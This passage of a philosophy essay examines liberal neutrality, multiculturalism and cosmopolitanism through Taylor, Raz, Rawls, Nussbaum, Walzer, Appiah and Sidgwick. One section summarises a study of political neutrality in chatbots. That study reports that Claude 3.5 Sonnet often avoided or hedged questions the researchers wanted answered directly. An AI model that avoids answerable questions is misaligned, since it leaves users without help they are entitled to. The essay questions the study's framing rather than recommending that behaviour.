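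Kymlicka's reply still has the state taking sides against some parents, though. In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, because further schooling threatened their way of life. Some of these parents would rather their children never seriously considered leaving the community. A state that makes sure every end stays open to question works against that wish.

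### Reasoning from inside a tradition

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre thought the liberals had a deeper problem than their picture of the self. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argues that traditions disagree about justice partly because they disagree about what counts as a good reason. Aristotelians start arguments about justice from the good of a human life in a particular kind of city. In a liberal society, he thinks, people start from what individuals want and reason by ranking and trading those wants.

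MacIntyre argues that liberal institutions admit every view only after translating it into a preference, and that the translation changes what the person meant. Suppose a town holds a hearing about a casino, and an Aristotelian testifies that gambling is bad for human beings. He isn't reporting a preference, but the official lists him among the residents who would prefer no casino because the procedure has no other way to record his testimony.

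Liberal thinkers set out to find principles that any rational person would accept, whatever their tradition. MacIntyre takes their unresolved disagreement over these principles as the best evidence that there are none. Liberalism has instead become a tradition itself, with its own classic texts, its own disputes about how to read them, and its own highest good, the survival of the liberal order. The disagreement among liberals is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Aristotelians have disagreed for even longer without concluding that there is nothing to find.

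MacIntyre denies that this makes all traditions equally good. A tradition can fall into crisis by its own standards, when its followers can't solve problems they recognise. A rival may then offer a solution and explain why the old methods had to fail. His earlier example was physics, where Galileo could explain the failures of his medieval predecessors. Defenders of the old view can recognise such a defeat without a neutral judge.

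In 1689 John Locke argued for toleration on Christian grounds. He said that God wants sincere belief and that force can produce only outward conformity, so a persecuting ruler fails by his own religion's standards. This argument reaches a liberal conclusion without liberal premises, but it persuades only people whose religion puts sincerity above conduct.

### Quebec's signs and Rushdie's novel

Taylor, who comes from Montreal, tests neutrality against three laws of Quebec, Canada's mostly French-speaking province. One broadly kept francophones and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, another required firms with more than fifty employees to work in French, and a third banned commercial signs in other languages. Canada's Charter of Rights (1982) gave citizens new grounds for challenging such laws. The Supreme Court struck down the sign ban, though it would have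 let Quebec require French alongside any other language on every sign. The province kept its ban by using a clause that lets legislatures temporarily override the courts.

Quebec's government favoured one conception of the good, since it treated the survival of French culture as a public aim whether or not every citizen shared it. A defender of neutrality could describe French as a resource like clean air, which the state keeps available for anyone who wants it. Taylor answers that the laws are also meant to ensure that there will be French speakers in the future who want to use the language. A government can hardly be neutral among people's wishes when its own decisions shape them.

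Taylor argues that a society like Quebec may organise itself around a shared good and still be liberal, provided it respects those who don't share that good and protects everyone's fundamental liberties, such as life, due process, speech and worship. He considers choosing the language of a shop sign a lesser privilege, which a government may restrict for a strong reason. The American philosopher Michael Walzer, commenting on the essay, called the two models Liberalism 1 and Liberalism 2.

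Kymlicka tried to protect minority cultures without giving up neutrality. He argued that people need an intact culture to choose how to live, and that some Indigenous Canadians may lose theirs through other people's decisions. Equal treatment can then require extra resources or rights, as it does for other unchosen disadvantages. Taylor thinks this argument may work for people now living in a threatened culture, but that it doesn't justify securing the culture for all future generations, which is what French Canadians mean by *la survivance*. Kymlicka could accept this and say that no government owes a culture permanent survival. Sadian accepts much of Taylor's view of identity, but also argues that it doesn't imply state support for declining ways of life.

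But Quebec's government couldn't have left the matter alone. As Kymlicka later pointed out, a state can do without an official church but not without a language, because teachers, judges and tax officials have to use one. Patten's neutrality of treatment fits this situation better than neutrality of justification because it requires fair support for each language, perhaps in proportion to its number of speakers.

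A harder case arose in 1989, when Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of Iran, called for the killing of the novelist Salman Rushdie over *The Satanic Verses*. Taylor disputes some liberals' belief that people of all cultures can meet on neutral ground if they keep religion out of politics. He argues that mainstream Islam does not separate the two in the Western way, and that the separation itself grew out of Christianity, where the word "secular" began. He concludes that liberalism is "a fighting creed" whose defenders have to draw a line somewhere, and that they may not make cultural exceptions for incitement to murder.

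The separation of religion and state has Christian origins, but that doesn't show that it suits only Christians, any more than the metre's French origins show that it suits only the French. More importantly, the separation leaves out a good that people can have only if their neighbours take part. A believer in a liberal state can pray, fast and raise her children in her faith, but she can't live in a society that obeys God's law together, which may be what she thinks God requires. Similarly, a French Canadian who wants French to be the common language needs his neighbours to speak it.

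Britain also failed to be neutral by liberals' own standard. Muslims tried to have Rushdie prosecuted for blasphemy, but in 1990 the judges refused because the offence protected only Christianity. Parliament abolished the offence in England and Wales in 2008. The law now treats Christians and Muslims equally, though the lack of protection from insult is a loss for believers of either faith who wanted it, but not for atheists.

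Taylor mentions another complaint from the Soviet Union. People there objected that Russians dominated everyone else, but they also complained, as Solzhenitsyn did, that communism was an alien imposition on everybody, Russians included. On this account, the system did not reflect any one culture, but that did not make it more acceptable to the people living under it.

Taylor finds it awkward to tell fellow citizens "This is how we do things here" when some of them belong to a culture that does things differently. He suggests presuming that any long-lived culture has something important to offer, and then studying it. People who judge an Indian raga by the standards of European keyboard music will miss what is good in it, so studying a culture includes learning new standards. But he refuses to promise a favourable verdict in advance, because then the verdict wouldn't depend on what the study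 found.

### London's traffic lights

Liberals could try to avoid these disputes by measuring freedom. If one society restricts its members less than another, perhaps it is more neutral among their ways of life, whatever its culture. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who popularized the term "negative liberty" for freedom from interference by others, thought such comparisons were possible. The European Liberal Forum's *Liberal Read 19 Two Concepts of Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* (2023) quotes his 1958 remark that the average Swede was a good deal freer than the average citizen of Spain or Albania.

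Taylor's *What's wrong with negative liberty* (2012), first published in 1979, contains what he calls a diabolical defence of Albania. The communist government there had abolished religion, while Britain had religious freedom. But Tirana, its capital, had far fewer traffic lights than London. Most people practise their religion at most once a week, while drivers stop at red lights every day. If freedom means the absence of restrictions and every restriction counts equally, Albania was freer than Britain.

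In an imaginary town, 100 people worship once a week and 500 drivers each stop at two red lights a day. A ban on worship would prevent 100 acts a week, while the lights stop drivers 7,000 times. Nobody thinks the lights are the greater loss of freedom. Taylor concludes that people rank freedoms by how much the purposes behind them matter.

Doyle (2020), in *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty*, replies that Taylor miscounted. Freedom of religion includes many freedoms, such as freedom in dress, schooling, work and art, as would be clear if the state forced everyone to be Amish. Traffic lights would also cause a serious loss of freedom if they controlled every step a person took. If each of the 100 worshippers loses 12 choices a day under the ban, they lose 8,400 a week in total, more than the traffic lights take away.

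But the lights can be counted the same way. A driver who has to stop can't go straight on, turn left or turn right, and if these count as three lost choices, the total is 21,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* points out that anyone comparing overall freedom has to decide how to divide up, count and weight a person's options. Doyle is right that there is more to freedom of religion than an hour on Sunday, but he hasn't shown that we can work out how much more by counting.

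The same problem arises in counting whom a value system includes, even for a judge who counts protections instead of individuals. One constitution for 100 people and 250 pigs might give each person protection from cruelty, a vote and the right to own property, for a total of 300 protections. Another might only protect the people and the pigs from cruelty, for a total of 350. The second seems more inclusive by this count, but counting local, regional and national votes separately raises the first total to 500.

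Someone therefore has to say which freedoms matter most, and for what. Doyle explains why liberals hesitate to do so. Taylor thinks people can be wrong about their own deepest purposes, and gives the cult leader Charles Manson as an example. Doyle answers that some outside authority would then have to define everyone's true purposes, and that obeying an authority is a strange form of freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin and the later Rawls instead stopped treating liberty as a quantity and defended a list of particular liberties on the basis of other values. Rawls chose his list by asking what free and equal citizens need, which is a narrower basis than a religion but still a view about which purposes matter.

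### Freedom that needs good options

The Oxford philosopher Joseph Raz rejected neutrality while remaining a liberal. *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) starts from personal autonomy, the ideal of people as part authors of their own lives. Raz imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food. The man can choose when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear, but these choices don't let him shape his own life. Autonomy therefore requires a range of worthwhile options as well as freedom from coercion.

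Individuals usually can't create those options alone. A couple can't have the kind of marriage they know unless other people recognise marriage and institutions support it. If the state ought to protect autonomy, Raz argues, it ought to help maintain valuable forms of life, since worthless options add nothing to autonomy. To do that, officials must judge which forms of life are valuable. Because coercion itself violates autonomy, he thinks the state should work mainly through subsidies, taxes and education and not ban bad choices that harm nobody.

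Raz also doubts that the duty to be neutral gives a state clear guidance. Suppose a country has sold grain for decades to one of two neighbours that now go to war. If it keeps selling, it feeds one army, and if it stops, it helps the other. Which policy is neutral depends on whether the baseline is the existing trade or no trade. The same question arises when a new church seeks a tax exemption that an older church already has.

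Kymlicka answers that worthwhile ways of life may need social support without needing the state to choose among them. People can argue about the good in churches, clubs and newspapers, where a minority doesn't first have to win over an official. The American philosopher Charles Larmore raises a different problem, which is that autonomy is itself a disputed ideal. Many people value belonging and tradition above directing their own lives, so a state built on autonomy takes sides against them.

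Raz can accept this charge. He thinks autonomy is how people prosper in modern societies, where jobs, marriages and friendships already depend on choice, and he doesn't claim that it is valuable always and everywhere. A liberal who argues this way admits having a standpoint and defends it as a good one for people in those societies.

### Among people who respect one another

Larmore's own defence of neutrality, in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), begins with a rule of conversation. When two people disagree but want to keep solving a problem together, each sets aside the beliefs the other rejects and looks for an argument based on beliefs they still share. Citizens who follow this rule when debating laws will arrive at neutral justifications without anyone giving up their religion.

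Larmore then asks why they should keep talking when one side could win by force. His answer is equal respect, which forbids making people obey rules that nobody can justify to them. In a later essay he concedes that this principle makes people look for common ground but isn't part of it, and that it binds them whether or not they agree to it. Neutrality therefore rests on a moral claim that isn't neutral.

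Rawls addresses the same difficulty in *Political Liberalism*. He argues that free people who reason well will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, because the evidence is complex and their experiences differ. He hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which a Catholic, a Kantian and an atheist each support the same constitution for their own reasons, and he no longer asks them to accept his principles as part of a complete philosophy. Such a consensus differs from a truce, which lasts only as long as the balance of power that produced it. Only "reasonable" citizens need to be part of this consensus, meaning those who regard one another as free and equal and will offer fair terms. Raz objected that anyone who recommends a theory of justice recommends it as correct, so Rawls can't avoid claiming that his own theory is true.

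An aristocrat may sincerely believe that birth gives some families the right to command. Officials can't justify one vote per person to him in terms he accepts, and Ackerman's rule forbids his best argument. The rules are not neutral toward him, though they are neutral between a Catholic and an atheist, who disagree about God but accept each other as equals. Even this limited neutrality is an achievement. People killed each other over religious differences for generations, and a law that gives believers and atheists alike freedom of worship leaves room for more ways of life than a law that establishes one church.

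People who reject equal respect might still accept toleration because they are tired of fighting. That would give them a reason to obey, but the result would only be a truce. Rawls didn't expect every society to share his starting point. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagines Kazanistan, a country where only Muslims may hold the highest offices but other religions are free to worship, and argues that liberal countries should tolerate it.

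The question of who is owed equal respect is harder, because no law can be neutral on it. A rancher and a Jain who believes that harming any animal is wrong may both accept equal respect among citizens but disagree about whether cattle have claims of their own. The official at the reservoir can leave religion to each household, but she must decide whether to count the cattle when she allocates the water. Rawls listed what we owe to animals among the questions his theory might not be able to answer. So liberal neutrality works among people who accept equal respect and roughly agree on who is owed it.

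### Approximating neutrality in AI

The debate about neutrality returned when people began asking chatbots about politics. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no system can achieve it. They point out that the ideal already affirms values such as tolerance, that the moderate position between left and right is itself a position, and that staying out of a conflict favours the stronger side. There are also technical obstacles, because developers train language models on slanted text and human ratings.

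They also note that judges can't easily verify neutrality of consequences, since outcomes are uncertain, or neutrality of intent, since motives are hidden. But they concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for anyone who accepts that it rests on values such as tolerance. The philosophers' argument ended close to this position. Neutrality that rests on no values is impossible, but it is too strong to call neutrality impossible among people who share a few.

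"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" takes from Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and proposes eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse the question, avoid it, set out all the reasonable views or disclose its bias. The term for setting out the reasonable views, "reasonable pluralism", comes from Rawls, as does the problem of who decides which views are reasonable. Developers can also make a whole system treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics or publish its biases. The eighth way is to have many systems with different biases, as with newspapers.

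Some of these methods conflict. Uniform neutrality requires a system to give roughly the same answer to a question whoever asks it, so a conservative and a socialist get roughly the same answer about rent control. Reflective neutrality gives each of them a system that shares their leanings, so they get different answers. Moving a system towards one kind of neutrality moves it away from the other, so Raz's remark about degrees helps only after someone has chosen which kind to measure.

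Fisher and colleagues also tested four models, all since replaced by newer ones, on questions about American politics. They decided in advance which kind of response suited each type of question and had one of the models, GPT-4o, classify the answers. Human checks on a small sample found 75% agreement. For matters of political opinion, they wanted several viewpoints, which GPT-4o gave 99.3% of the time. For statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they wanted a direct answer with no balancing. GPT-4o gave one to 64.6% of these questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet laid out several views on 68.8% and avoided 16.7%.

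They describe Claude as the most cautious of the four because it often avoided questions it was supposed to answer. That assessment assumes that human rights are settled and taxes are not, the same line drawn by the liberalism Taylor calls a fighting creed. Someone who rejects part of the Declaration would see Claude's survey of opinions as neutral and GPT-4o's direct answer as partisan.

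## Nussbaum's citizen of the world and her critics

The defenders of the neutral state asked how to be fair to fellow citizens and mostly left foreigners for later. Nussbaum (1994), in *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism*, argued that a person's primary allegiance belongs to the community of all human beings, not to fellow citizens. *Boston Review* published the essay with 29 replies, eleven of which reappeared with five new essays in the book *For Love of Country* (1996). Most of the critics also wanted Americans to care about foreigners, but they doubted that anyone could, or needed to, do so as a citizen of the world.

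### Circles around the self

Nussbaum was answering the philosopher Richard Rorty, who had urged the American left to take pride in its country. She took her example from *The Home and the World*, a novel by the Bengali writer Rabindranath Tagore about a nationalist boycott of foreign goods. The landlord Nikhil will serve India but won't worship it, and his wife finds this dull beside the speeches of his nationalist friend. Nussbaum thinks Tagore saw that pride in a nation and pride in a faction are closely related, because once a man has put being Indian first on the basis of where he was born, he has no principled reason not to put being Hindu first, and then being an upper-caste landlord.

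Her alternative uses an image from the Stoic Hierocles. Each person stands at the centre of concentric circles: the self, close family, other relatives, neighbours, city, country and, outermost, humanity. The task is to draw the circles inwards, treating strangers more like fellow townspeople. Nobody has to stop loving their family. Nussbaum says that parents don't really think their own children matter more than other people's, but may still give their own far more love because children on the whole do better that way. A hundred parents who split their attention evenly among a hundred children would bring them all up badly.

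Nussbaum's main argument against limiting fellowship to compatriots is that it is inconsistent. Rorty wanted shared American values to join people across race, class and religion. Nussbaum asks why those values should lose their force at the border, and why people from China should be our fellows when they live in the United States but not when they live in China. *Neglecting History*, in Boston Review, answers on behalf of the American founders that immigrants have sworn allegiance to the republic's universal principles. But most Americans became citizens at birth without swearing anything, and a democrat in Shanghai may hold the same principles. An oath can create extra duties among the people who take it, but it doesn't make anyone else count for less.

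This argument rests on the premise that birthplace is an accident, since anyone might have been born in any nation. The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb objected in the book that parents, ancestry, religion and nationality are essential to a person, not accidental. She may be right that a woman raised by other parents in another language would have been a different woman. But that would not settle whether an essential trait entitles anyone to better treatment. Few people think that someone's genes entitle them to more clean water, for example, though genes are about as essential as any trait.

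The premise also reaches further than Nussbaum took it. In *The Cosmopolitan Illusion*, Lee Harris, another critic, reconstructs her argument as the claim that humanity is the only non-arbitrary place to draw the line. But nobody earns membership of a species either. Her 1994 essay depends on the Stoic idea that reason and moral capacity deserve respect, which, like Kant's line, excludes cattle. In *The Capabilities Approach and Ethical Cosmopolitanism*, Nussbaum (2007) agrees with Rawls that his theory has trouble with animals, and blames its assumption that the parties to a contract are roughly equal in power.

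### Allegiance from the centre outwards

Walzer replied, in Boston Review's *Spheres of Affection*, that he wasn't aware of any world that one could be a citizen of. He said nobody had offered him citizenship, explained the decision procedures or shown him the calendar of holidays. In Boston Review's *Asking the Right Questions*, Nussbaum answered that she was describing an ideal, like Plato's city, which a person can live by even if it exists nowhere. Her answer seems sufficient, since there was no world government when Diogenes called himself a citizen of the world.

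Walzer's other objection is better. He finds the circles more helpful than the idea of world citizenship, but thinks they show how odd it is to owe one's primary allegiance to the outermost one. Nussbaum quotes Plutarch's advice to regard all human beings as our fellow citizens and neighbours. This analogy means something only to people who already know what it is to have neighbours. So Walzer would start from the inner circles and work outwards, accepting that obligations weaken as they spread. He also warns that cosmopolitanism can go as badly wrong as patriotism. He counts fascism as a perversion of patriotism, and the communism of Lenin and Mao, which taught people to look past their nations, as a perversion of cosmopolitanism.

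The American philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized the idea that world citizens owe their loyalty to universal reason. In *For the Sake of Reason*, published in Boston Review, he grants that people can reason well or badly about morality, but argues that they always do so within some tradition. When members of different traditions argue, they often have to renegotiate what counts as reasoning. Reason therefore can't supply neutral values to people who regard their own tradition as merely an accident of birth. If someone asked him why discrimination is wrong, Putnam would tell a fellow believer that God made everyone in his image, and might tell an unbeliever that other people are, in Dickens's phrase, "fellow passengers to the grave". Both reasons come from particular traditions but apply to all human beings.

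Judith Butler, an American philosopher known for work on gender, doubted that anyone had finished working out what is universal. Butler's example in Boston Review's *Kantians in Every Culture* is lesbian and gay rights. In 1994 some mainstream human rights groups still questioned whether these were universal rights, and people in some cultures thought that granting them would undermine universality itself. Butler still saw a use for universal claims, because a group can claim a right as universal when current conventions exclude it, and the claim may change those conventions. Working out what is universal means translating between cultures, and it may never be finished. Butler also warned against searching other cultures for examples of one's own principle, as if "a Kantian may be found in every culture".

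Nussbaum wrote that she favoured the kind of process Butler had described, and that Americans can't assume their own central values are the best ones for world deliberation. This concedes a lot, because if nobody has the universal values yet, a citizen of the world owes her first allegiance to values still under negotiation, and she has to negotiate them from her own standpoint.

In *Why Democracy Needs Patriotism*, published in Boston Review, Taylor did not object to the standpoint itself, but worried that democracies that redistribute wealth need citizens to feel more solidarity with one another than with humanity in general. He added that if secular Indians gave up on the idea of India, Hindu chauvinists would define it for them. Nussbaum agreed that politicians often have to appeal to patriotism, but wanted them to do it as Lincoln did at Gettysburg, by praising the nation for its dedication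 to a general human ideal. She compared this with her love of English. She depends on it for everything she can say as a writer, but doesn't think it is better than other languages just because it is hers.

In *Toward a globally sensitive patriotism*, Nussbaum (2008) moved further towards her critics, withdrawing the claims that duties to humanity always take precedence and that particular duties get their force from universal ones. One reason, drawn from Rawls, was that many reasonable citizens value their family or their God for its own sake, so a state shouldn't rest its principles on a doctrine that implies this is a mistake. The other was that, on rereading Marcus Aurelius, she decided his way of uprooting particular attachments would leave most people's lives empty of meaning. She now recommends an "uneven dialectical oscillation", in which people accept some strong duties to humanity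 and then ask how far they may favour those they love. Plenty of decent people probably live like this, but it is hardly a rule for settling conflicts between duties, and the official at the reservoir would learn from it mainly that she ought to feel torn.

### A minimum without a foundation

Walzer explains the relation between local and universal morality more fully in *Thick and Thin* (1994). He starts from news pictures of people marching in Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what the signs meant and could have marched too, although he didn't share the marchers' culture. The marchers wanted officials to stop lying to them and the police to stop making arbitrary arrests.

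Walzer thinks morality is "thick" from the start, a whole way of life with its own stories, roles and obligations. He rejects the explanation that all human beings begin with a few universal rules, which each culture then elaborates. In his view, a "thin" morality appears on special occasions, such as a revolt against tyranny, when people from different thick moralities recognise something in each other's demands. When the marchers in such a revolt later argued about how to share out health care, they would draw on their own history, and an American would have much less to contribute.

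The thin part is real, and people will fight for it. But Walzer thinks nobody can build a complete morality on it, a sort of moral Esperanto, because it exists only within the thick moralities that share it. He makes the same complaint about philosophers who try to start from neutral rules of discussion, as Ackerman did with his spaceship, because people who will sit down as equals and give one another reasons already live in something like a democratic culture.

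Walzer is probably right about how people arrive at the moral minimum, but this doesn't settle what justifies it. People learned to count by counting things like sheep and jars, but arithmetic isn't justified by facts about sheep or jars. Walzer could answer that morality, unlike arithmetic, has no proofs to justify it independently of how people learned it.

Using the shared minimum as a standard creates a bigger problem, because it keeps every blind spot that the traditions share. Greeks, Persians and Egyptians all accepted slavery, so a minimum drawn from their common ground would have allowed it too. It would also leave out any right that most traditions deny, like those in Butler's example. What human moralities have in common will also be of little help with minds that no human tradition has dealt with.

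### The view from the departure lounge

Calhoun's complaint about privileged outlooks also appears in "The Class Consciousness of Frequent Travelers" (2002), which describes cosmopolitans who move easily between countries because they have credit cards and passports that border guards like. Calhoun (2017), in *A Cosmopolitanism of Connections*, adds that much cosmopolitanism is a style that takes money to maintain. After a Singaporean leader divided the population into "cosmopolitans" and "heartlanders", a local blogger joked that travel was the true measure of a cosmopolitan, and that his readers hadn't been anywhere because they had no money. A contributor to the 1994 debate had already written, in Boston Review's *Enlightened Patriotism*, that an international corporate executive may regard himself as the ultimate cosmopolitan.

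Cosmopolitans' privilege is a reason to suspect their view but does not refute it, and not all of them were privileged. Diogenes slept in a tub, and the Stoic Epictetus had been a slave. Distrust of universal claims can also serve the powerful. Bruce Robbins, reviewing the book in *Cosmopolitanism and boredom*, notes that American intellectuals can shield their country from foreign criticism by presenting the world's most powerful nation as one more small culture threatened by a tyrannical universalism.

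Calhoun is right that there is a blind spot, because Nussbaum had called nationality a "morally irrelevant characteristic". A professor who can travel freely might easily think so, but a refugee without papers knows that citizenship decides whether she can work, see a doctor or get a court to hear her case. By 2008 Nussbaum accepted something close to this objection, arguing that a liberal, democratic nation-state is an important good for all human beings because it gives them a say in the institutions that shape their lives. But the refugee also has more to gain than almost anyone from the idea that a person's moral standing doesn't depend on citizenship. So the correction adds the nation-state to the goods Nussbaum recognizes, while her view still applies to everyone.

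Calhoun wants to ground cosmopolitanism in the connections between people instead of in their equal value as human beings. His example is a river that feeds fishing villages, irrigates farms, supplies a city with drinking water and drives a turbine, so that what one group does to the water affects the others. This approach would help the official at the reservoir, who needs to know who depends on whom. It helps less with a hermit who has no trade, religion or relatives but still has a claim to water. Calhoun does keep equal value in his account, as a valuable but limited idea.

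### Universality plus difference

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who grew up between Ghana and England, thinks that people can care about everybody from somewhere in particular, a position he calls rooted cosmopolitanism. Appiah and White (2019), in *The Cosmopolitan Impulse in an Entangled World*, discuss his formula "universality plus difference", which means that everybody matters but they needn't all live the same kind of life. A parent with one toy to give who doesn't mind whether it goes to their own child or the child next door has failed as a parent. Appiah thinks people owe special concern to their children and fellow citizens, as long as they do no harm to others, whereas in 1994 Nussbaum defended such concern as a good way of serving children in general.

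Himmelfarb had also objected that justice, reason and the love of humanity are mainly Western values. Appiah answers that thinkers in the Sanskrit and Confucian traditions had ideas like tolerance and rational inquiry long ago, and that Jews and Quakers couldn't attend Oxford or Cambridge until the nineteenth century. Calling the values Western flatters the West and puts everyone else off. To show what human beings have in common, Appiah imagines in *Making Conversation* that a time traveller takes a normal baby girl born forty thousand years ago to a family in New York, where she would be ready for college in eighteen years. The thought experiment works well, but only for human beings, so "everybody" in his formula means every human being.

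In *Cosmopolitanism* (2006), the book that "Making Conversation" introduces, Appiah calls universalists who reject the second half of the formula counter-cosmopolitans. His main example is a kind of radical Islamism whose followers recruit from every nation, look down on local custom and want one community for the whole human race. In scope, they are as cosmopolitan as anybody. But Appiah holds that there are many values worth living by, that nobody can live by all of them, and that everyone's knowledge is provisional, so strangers may have something to teach. The counter-cosmopolitans think that there is one right way for everyone and that they know it. Appiah will talk with people who believe this, but he won't tolerate killing or coercion based on it. In the interview he says that societies may arrange life differently "provided they respect basic human rights".

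The reasons behind this limit aren't neutral. Anyone who believes that God revealed one law for all humanity won't accept that living by it is one "experiment in living" among many, and, like the believer in a liberal state, loses the good of keeping that law together with everyone else. The limit itself is more even-handed, because it also stops cosmopolitans from using force to spread their way of life. A reply in Boston Review had criticized Nussbaum for leaving it unclear whether a cosmopolitan should respect dictatorships or overthrow them. Appiah's test is whether intervening would make things better, and he thinks the American invasion of Iraq failed it. He uses rights to judge what is wrong and likely results to decide whether to act. This at least outlines a rule for handling conflicts, though a believer in the one law would object to the rights and might have a different idea of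 "better".

### Graded love, impartial care and compassion

In *Varieties of Cosmopolitanism*, Flanagan (2025) responds to a set of papers whose contributors looked for cosmopolitan ideas in Chinese and Buddhist thought. These traditions differ widely on the four choices.

In fifth-century BCE China, Mozi taught impartial care. He argued that a man going off to war would leave his family with a friend who cares for others as for himself, even if the man scoffed at the doctrine. A friend partial to the man's family would presumably be a better choice still. The Confucian Mencius protested that impartial care amounts to having no father. He thought that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and that people should extend this feeling outwards from home, where it is strongest, which is close to what Walzer asked for. Flanagan adds that in Confucianism "weighting is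 not trumping", meaning that people may give extra weight to their own family but must still harmonise its needs with the equally important needs of others.

Buddhists extend compassion to all sentient beings. In the eighth century, the Indian monk Śāntideva asked what is so special about oneself, given that everyone wants to avoid suffering.

| | Mencius | Mozi | Śāntideva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All human beings, with a lesser kindness to animals | All people "under heaven" | Every sentient being |
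| Goods | Virtue and the right relationships | Food, social order and a growing population | Release from suffering and from the craving behind it |
| Weights | Strongest for family, weaker with distance | Equal | Equal |
| Conflict rule | Harmonise the claims | Do what benefits everyone | Accept one being's suffering to end that of many |
| Why it should bind everyone | All human beings have the same first feelings | Heaven cares for all alike | Suffering is bad whoever has it |

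Śāntideva's view has the widest scope of the three. A Confucian needn't agree that it is wider overall, because it treats a son's love for his father, which Mencius puts near the centre of a good life, as one of the attachments that keep people suffering.

Flanagan doubts that concern for outsiders is enough to make a tradition cosmopolitan, since every ethical theory he knows of endorses some. He also takes seriously one contributor's reading of Confucius. According to Guoxiang Peng, Confucius wanted to learn about other people's ways, yet thought it best if his own conception of the good life spread throughout the world. Flanagan thinks followers of almost every ethical tradition have dreamed of theirs being the universal one. Another contributor, Yong Li, interprets the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven", as justifying a world order in which the more moral states rule the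 others. Peng disputes this interpretation. Any such order would also need somebody to decide which states are more moral.

According to Flanagan, the contributors all see merit in cosmopolitanism as Western philosophers describe it, and they ask how far their own traditions support it. Butler's warning about finding a Kantian in every culture applies to this approach. A Mohist making the comparison might instead ask what Kant says about securing the grain supply, and a Buddhist might start with his remarks on the treatment of dogs.

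## Utilitarians and the point of view of the universe

About eleven hundred years after Śāntideva asked what is special about oneself, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick came to a similar thought without Buddhist premises. He believed that anyone who reasoned carefully enough would come to it too. Sidgwick was a utilitarian: he held that the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total happiness, no matter whose it is.

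The official at the reservoir gets more guidance from utilitarianism than from Mencius or Nussbaum. On this view, she should count every creature that can feel, estimate how much each would suffer without water, treat equal amounts of suffering as equally bad, and choose the allocation that leaves the least suffering. These instructions settle scope, goods, weights and the conflict rule. She still needs a way to compare a thirsty heron with a thirsty child, and an explanation of why the instructions bind people who never agreed to them.

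### An axiom about everybody's good

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907, first published 1874), Sidgwick looked for moral principles that were both certain and informative, and found that most of the famous ones were only certain. The principle of justice that we ought to give every man his own is uninformative because "his own" means whatever he ought to have. Sidgwick had the same complaint about the Stoics, who advised people to live according to nature, explained that nature makes reason supreme in human beings, and then said that reason commands people to live according to nature.

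Sidgwick's own principle starts from how a sensible person views her own life. She doesn't care less about next year merely because it comes later, though she may discount it because it is less certain. She thinks of her good on the whole as the sum of her goods at different times. Sidgwick thinks people form the idea of universal good in the same way, by comparing and adding up the goods of all human or sentient individuals. He finds it self-evident that any one individual's good matters no more than any other's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", unless there is reason to expect more good in one case. He also finds it evident that a rational being ought to aim at good generally and not merely at a part of it. It follows that each person must care about anyone else's good as much as her own.

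The weak point in the utilitarian argument is the step from one life to many. When a woman has a tooth filled, the person who endures the drill also avoids the toothache. When one person suffers so that another can gain more, nobody is compensated for the suffering. Rawls made this objection in *A Theory of Justice*, writing that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. Sidgwick himself thought it just as reasonable for a person to put her own happiness first as to promote everyone's, because the difference between her and everybody else is real and matters to her. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, explains that it kept Sidgwick from concluding that utilitarianism is the only rational answer to what we ought to do.

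The axiom also leaves open what anyone's good is, so Sidgwick argued for happiness separately. He thought that the processes of a living body, considered only as matter in motion, were neither good nor bad, so whatever makes life desirable must lie in consciousness. He then asked whose happiness counts, and answered that it seems "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out any pleasure of any sentient being. Pepper excluded plants from her theory for much the same reason. Someone who values a forest for its own sake would reject Sidgwick's argument about matter in motion, before the question of whose happiness counts arises.

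Utilitarians can give everyone's happiness equal weight without expecting each person to help everyone equally. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, wanted everybody to count for one and nobody for more than one. Sidgwick treats this as a rule for adding up happiness, which leaves open how people should divide their time and effort. People know their own wants best and work hardest for themselves and those close to them, so there would be less happiness if everyone attended equally to everyone. In 1994, Nussbaum made much the same argument for parents' special care for their children.

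### How far a person can step back

Calhoun used "a view from nowhere" as an accusation. Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), treated it as something people can approach by degrees. A person begins with how things look to her, then forms a picture of the world that includes her and her way of looking at it. She can then step back from that picture too. Physicists have gone a long way in this direction by leaving out qualities that depend on human senses, such as colour and smell.

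Nagel thought that even a detailed science of the cockroach's sense of taste wouldn't tell us exactly how scrambled eggs taste to a cockroach, and that the gap may be deeper for values and ways of life. He concluded that part of reality is available only from particular points of view, so a person who tries to get outside all of them ends up with less of the truth. If she steps back far enough from human life, she may find that nothing in it seems to matter.

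In ethics, Nagel thought that the reason to relieve pain remains when we step back from our own point of view. If a woman has a bad headache and considers it merely as somebody's headache, there is still a reason for it to stop, and anyone who could stop it has that reason. But if she badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro, this gives her a reason to train and save money without giving strangers a reason to help her. Philosophers call reasons of the first kind agent-neutral and the second agent-relative. Nagel accepted both, so he agreed with Sidgwick about pain but not about personal ambitions such as the climb.

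However, pain might still count as bad after Nagel steps back from his own point of view only because he stops at a convenient point. A person who ignores *whose* headache it is has still kept the outlook of a creature that minds headaches.

### What evolution might explain

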